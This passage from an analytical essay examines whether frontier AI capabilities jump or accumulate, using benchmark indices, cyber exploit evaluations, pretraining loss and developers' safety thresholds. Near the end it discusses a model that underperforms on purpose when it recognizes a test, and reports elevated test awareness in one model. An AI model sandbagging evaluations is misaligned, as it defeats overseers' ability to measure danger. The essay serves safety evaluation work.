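The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it, depending on which model was the breakpoint. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the higher figure depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only model that came after Opus 4.6.

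A wide range like this is what a single unusually good model would produce, even if the underlying pace never changed. Suppose a developer's models improve by 15 points a year and the newest lands 6 points above the trend. If the later line simply runs from the breakpoint to the newest model, the ratios are:

| Breakpoint | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the newest model | 51 | 3.4 |
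| 5 months before | 29 | 2.0 |
| 8 months before | 24 | 1.6 |

Later models are better evidence of whether the pace has changed. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line through the models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos was about 5.8 points above the line, and Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 above it, which is within the margin of error for that model. The line rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of the trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this lead to Mythos's larger size. If he is right, some of the lead may come from accumulated knowledge, since ADeLe found that knowledge increases with model size.

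By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview shifted the trend line upward once but did not permanently speed up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later analysed scores that included unreleased Anthropic models. Forum user dprkay (2026) writes in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's assessment rules out a one-time jump alone, but that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. dprkay also replotted METR's graph, which looks quite different with only public models, only Opus models or no trend lines.

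Even a lasting change in the rate of progress would not show what caused it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Such training can either teach new combinations or make old ones more reliable, so this explanation fits both reorganization and accumulation.

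Anthropic was mainly trying to find out whether AI had sped up its research. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but kept the details secret. It also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would make overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because computing power also limits research. These findings don't show how the model's reasoning changed, because human researchers could have invented a training method that reorganized it or just found better data.

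### What a single index leaves out

A single index describes each model with one number, so a change of structure can show up only as misfit between that number and the model's benchmark scores. Suppose a model learns a new way of combining facts that raises its scores on 4 of 40 benchmarks from 10% to 80%, a gain of 3.6 logits on each, and leaves its other scores unchanged. An index that averages the changes with equal weight rises by only about 0.36 logits. A general improvement that took a typical benchmark from 50% to 59% would raise the index by the same amount.

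The difference would appear in the residuals, the gaps between a model's actual scores and the scores its index value predicts. The reorganized model would score far above prediction on four benchmarks and slightly below it on the other 36. Developers should therefore publish residuals with the index. But this pattern is only a reason to investigate further, because contamination of four benchmarks would produce the same result.

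The slope ratio also assumes that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. As the dispute over logits shows, test answers alone can't establish this, and stretching the scale mildly could make a slightly curved trend look straight. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos look stronger or weaker. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos precisely.

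### A jump in hacking ability

Domain tests come closer to measuring a particular danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. Most of them test whether a model can develop exploits, which use a known weakness to make software do something it shouldn't. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

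Some early comparisons used a checkpoint of Mythos that was barely better than GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Scores on several benchmarks were also too close to the maximum to show the difference. Someone who had tested the early checkpoint on those benchmarks would have missed the improvement.

The evidence on finding new weaknesses is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations was above its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so much of the rise could come from more searching. When curl's maintainers used Mythos on their heavily checked software, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses.

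Neither the index nor the vulnerability counts distinguish between carrying out the parts of an attack and combining them. A Firefox test in a later system card comes closer. In 250 trials, Anthropic gave each model crashes from an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. A model got half credit for gaining control of a register (a small storage slot inside the processor) and full credit for a complete exploit.

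| Model | At least half credit | Full exploit | Full exploits per partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

From Opus 5 to Mythos 5, partial success became about 0.3 logits easier and full success 1.9 logits easier. This resembles the saltus pattern. A second test, with other software, gave a similar result. Both models made some progress on about 80% of the targets, but Mythos 5 completed 13 exploits and Opus 5 only 4.

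It is too early to call this result reorganization. If about a tenth of the Firefox trials can't produce even partial success, both models were near the highest possible rate of partial success, and a general improvement could show only in the full exploits. Finishing an exploit may also require specialist knowledge that partial success doesn't. Mythos 5 may also have had more training on such tasks, since Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. To tell these explanations apart, testers would need separate questions on each step, including the last ones, and a series of checkpoints from one model.

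The word "chaining" can also mislead, because it has different meanings in security and in the MHC. Security researchers use it when an attacker combines several small weaknesses to create a serious one, and two of Anthropic's partners, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, reported that Mythos could do this. In the MHC's terms, that is usually coordination, because such an attack fails if its steps come in the wrong order. Chaining in the MHC involves steps that can come in any order, such as trying the same attack on a hundred computers.

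### From never to always

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so.

Nobody had planted a way into this network, and both models did original security research to get in, so it is very unlikely that they had memorized the whole attack. However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. If GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the exercise without that access, some of the difference in results comes from the extra access.

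All-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement at each step look like a new ability, because the final result changes from never succeeding to always succeeding. Never succeeding is also weak evidence when there are few attempts, since a model with a 26% chance of success would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. In earlier exercises of this kind, the institute also reported how many steps each model completed on average, which matters more here than the final result. If GPT-5.6 Sol could do nearly every step when it started from the right place, but couldn't get through the whole network, reorganization would be a serious possibility. If it failed many of the individual steps, better components might explain the whole change.

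The exercise was still a useful warning because it measured something close to the actual danger. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's decision to give both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk.

### Falling pretraining loss

Loss might give an earlier warning because developers can measure it before they post-train a model. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about 7.1 times as fast. With loss measured in natural logarithms, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, fell by 2% a year in the first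 period and 14% a year in the second.

This is a striking change, but it could come from either reorganization or accumulation. Loss is an average over every token, and a model can lower it by learning common function names as well as by reasoning better. If a new way of combining facts lowered the loss by a full point, but only on one token in a thousand, the average would fall by 0.001, too little to notice beside 0.156.

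The timing may also have an ordinary explanation. Another forum user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of human research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing. That seems right, since a backlog could produce the same bend without any change in how fast researchers make discoveries.

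A model's capability can jump without a change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If that training taught o3 new combinations, evaluators could not have predicted them from its pretraining loss.

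In the opposite case, OpenAI's loss broke its trend while ECI and METR's own capability index did not. A Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes a research note in which METR tentatively suggests that this happened because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can often reason at length.

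These limitations matter because loss may soon become part of safety policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but warns that using it as a limit has drawbacks, including that developers could respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning.

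### A general stage says little about one danger

People often reason at different levels in different subjects, and language models can be at least as uneven. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet Mythos 5 completed 221 Firefox exploits in 250 trials, while Opus 5 completed 131. A regulator who relied on the general score would have considered the two models equally dangerous.

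A general stage would have the same weakness. A model that reaches order 11 on laundry problems could reach only order 9 in planning a network attack, or the reverse. To assess network attacks, evaluators need component and coordination questions about networks, and they need separate questions for biology and AI research.

Frontier models would probably solve nearly all the laundry problems, so a stage-based alarm would have to rely on the upper orders of the scale, which are the least tested. If testers used only the better-tested orders, these models would already be at the top, and further progress would not change their stage.

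Safety testers already have this problem with ordinary tests. Anthropic used to give its models automated research tasks that any model able to greatly speed up AI development would be able to pass. Opus 5 beat the best human scores, or thresholds based on them, on all but two, so the tasks can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. When an earlier model passed most such tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's evaluators have the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

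It may also be hard to assign an order to what remains to be tested. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was especially strong when it got clear and frequent feedback, but still below expert level at open-ended research, which takes judgement and foresight. It's not obvious which lower-order actions a researcher coordinates when choosing a promising question.

### Danger without reorganization

Even a perfect test of reorganization would miss some dangers, because a model can become dangerous by knowing more, working faster or costing less. If an attack costs $10 per attempt and works 1% of the time, one success costs $1,000 on average. If the cost per attempt falls to 10 cents, a success costs $10, although the model reasons no better. In the UK institute's exercise, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

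The thresholds in current safety frameworks reflect this. A framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities require stronger protection. These are some of Anthropic's thresholds, with a judgement in the last column that is not Anthropic's:

| Threshold | What it covers | Could accumulation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Probably |
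| CB-2 | Help with novel ones | Less likely |
| Cyber Tier 1 | Substantial help with attacks that use known methods | Probably |
| Cyber Tier 2 | Complete attacks without human help, including new methods | Less likely |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all of Anthropic's research staff, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Replacement less likely, acceleration quite possibly |

The danger at CB-1 is partly that a model gives more people access to existing expert knowledge, which doesn't require a new way of reasoning. Anthropic applies CB-1 protections to Mythos 5.1 but judged that the model did not reach CB-2. The model reliably extended and recombined published knowledge, but reviewers rarely found its ideas novel, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project. This last weakness seems like a coordination failure, but nobody has tested it against chains of the same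 length.

Speed can matter even when the ideas are ordinary. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the decision not to apply CB-2, but wants to know which number would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

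Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard such thresholds are to apply. The company considers it crossed if models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. It has described the second condition as two years of progress in one. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate is too close to 2 to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Knowing whether its models had reorganized wouldn't settle the question either, because the threshold concerns the pace of research.

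### Missed warnings and false alarms

A test for rare jumps will produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer tests 100 checkpoints in a year and a dangerous jump occurs at two of them. Suppose also that the test detects 80% of jumps and gives a false alarm at 5% of the other checkpoints. On average, it will raise about 6.5 alarms, of which 1.6 are real, so about three in four are false.

If a second, independent test of the same quality had to confirm each alarm, 84% of the confirmed alarms would be real, but the developer would miss 36% of the jumps instead of 20%. It's better to respond to the first alarm with a small step, such as testing more checkpoints or restricting access for a few days, and to require more evidence for a long pause.

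The alarm's sensitivity should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing a jump is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary investigation, investigating is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real jump is above about 1%. This is a reason to make the alarm sensitive, though staff who have investigated twenty false alarms may take the next one less seriously. Anthropic had a mild version of this problem with Mythos. Early on, employees claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution, but each contribution turned out to be smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind.

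A warning must also come early enough to act on. Anthropic saw signs during training that Mythos would be very capable, and reviewed its alignment for 24 hours before employees began to use it widely on 24 February 2026. The analysis of its slope ratio appeared six weeks later. Anthropic notes that the ratio reflects the work that went into building Mythos, not what Mythos might contribute to later models. Public tests come even later, and never cover models that a company keeps private.

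### What a complexity test could add

A complexity test would be most useful before a model reaches a threshold, for deciding what to test more closely. Testers could break a dangerous task into its parts. They could then write questions like the toll problems, with components, chains and coordinations, in a harmless setting that resembles the real one. For network attacks, the components might be finding a weakness, obtaining a password and moving to another machine in a practice network.

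The results would suggest different responses:

| Components | Coordination | What testers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Continue routine tests |
| Strong | Weak | Test checkpoints more often, and with more support |
| Strong | Strong in one domain | Test that danger directly, and look for similar training data |
| Strong | Strong in several domains | Repeat the direct tests for every danger |

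The second row is the most valuable, because the score for the whole task is still too low to cause concern. Opus 4.8 was roughly in this position in the Firefox test, where it got at least halfway in 69% of trials but finished in only 9%. Two months later, Opus 5 finished in 52%. A tester who followed only the Opus models and looked only at full exploits would have had little warning. But this is one case chosen in hindsight, and no one knows how often such a gap closes quickly. Testers would need records from many models and tasks to estimate how likely that is.

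Tests should give the model worked examples, tools and repeated attempts, since attackers can do the same. In one exploit benchmark, automatically prompting Opus 5 to keep trying whenever it stopped early raised its average from 9.6 to 10.1 of 16 steps. A model that can coordinate an attack only with help is already dangerous if the help is easy to provide, and the next model may not need it.

Under the last row of the table, the test would help testers decide when to retest other domains, which direct tests can't easily do. If a model improved at coordination problems involving tolls, timetables and networks at the same time, its old biology results would be out of date even if nobody had trained it on biology. If only its network score improved, practice on similar tasks would be the more likely cause. Current frameworks mostly assess each danger separately, so testers have no rule for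 when a finding in one domain should lead them to retest another.

Weak results on coordination questions should never be a reason to skip testing the dangerous task directly. The model may be able to do the task through a shortcut that doesn't require that coordination, or it may underperform on purpose when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 found no deliberate underperformance, but the model showed elevated awareness that it was being tested. A model that deliberately failed only the coordination questions would get the same results as one that had mastered the parts but couldn't yet combine them.
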